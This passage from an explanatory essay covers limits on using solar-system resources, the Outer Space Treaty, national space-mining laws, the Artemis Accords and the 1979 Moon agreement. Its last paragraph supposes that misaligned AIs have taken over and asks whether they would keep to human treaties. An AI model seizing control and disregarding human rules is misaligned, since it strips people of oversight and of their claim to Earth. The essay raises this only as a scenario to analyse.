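of what is available. With 60 years to stop and a doubling time of 20 years, that is an eighth. With ten years to stop and a doubling every year, it is less than a thousandth.

A limit on total use would not by itself protect Earth. Elvis and Milligan allow heavy use of one place if people use others less, so factions could comply by sparing Mars and building all over Earth. Earth's crust is only about half a percent of its mass, so if the limit were measured by mass, a faction could strip away the whole crust and still be far below one-eighth. Elvis and Milligan suggest measuring planets by surface area, which would protect anything living there much better.

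Proposals to protect other worlds often cite the Antarctic Treaty as proof that such rules can work, according to *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Antarctica's mining ban has not yet been tested by anyone who could mine there at a profit.

### What space law reserves

The main space agreement, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, forbids countries from claiming the Moon, planets or any other part of space as territory. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and requires countries to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. But it leaves every country free to use space and sets aside no planet, asteroid or share of sunlight as a reserve. It resembles the Antarctic Treaty before the mining ban, with a stronger rule against claims and much weaker inspection.

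Governments disagree about whether mining counts as a forbidden claim. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own what they extract, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, take the same view. Under this interpretation, anyone can own the metal they take from an asteroid, though nobody can own the asteroid itself. This is close to the open access under which whalers raced one another for whales. A 1979 agreement on the Moon called for an international system to manage its resources, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

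Several groups want clearer rules. A United Nations working group has been drafting non-binding principles for the use of space resources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races for resources beyond Earth among the problems people should prepare for. It recommends starting work now on a legal framework for property claims in space, because some agreements may be possible only before AI speeds up technological progress.

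All of these rules bind governments, and through them companies and citizens. Misaligned AIs that had taken over would have no obvious reason to obey them. They might still adopt an existing rule if they needed one quickly and it suited them all, as two drivers who meet on an empty road usually keep to the side they already know. They could adopt a clear rule that left Earth and its sunlight to humanity, but no current treaty contains one.
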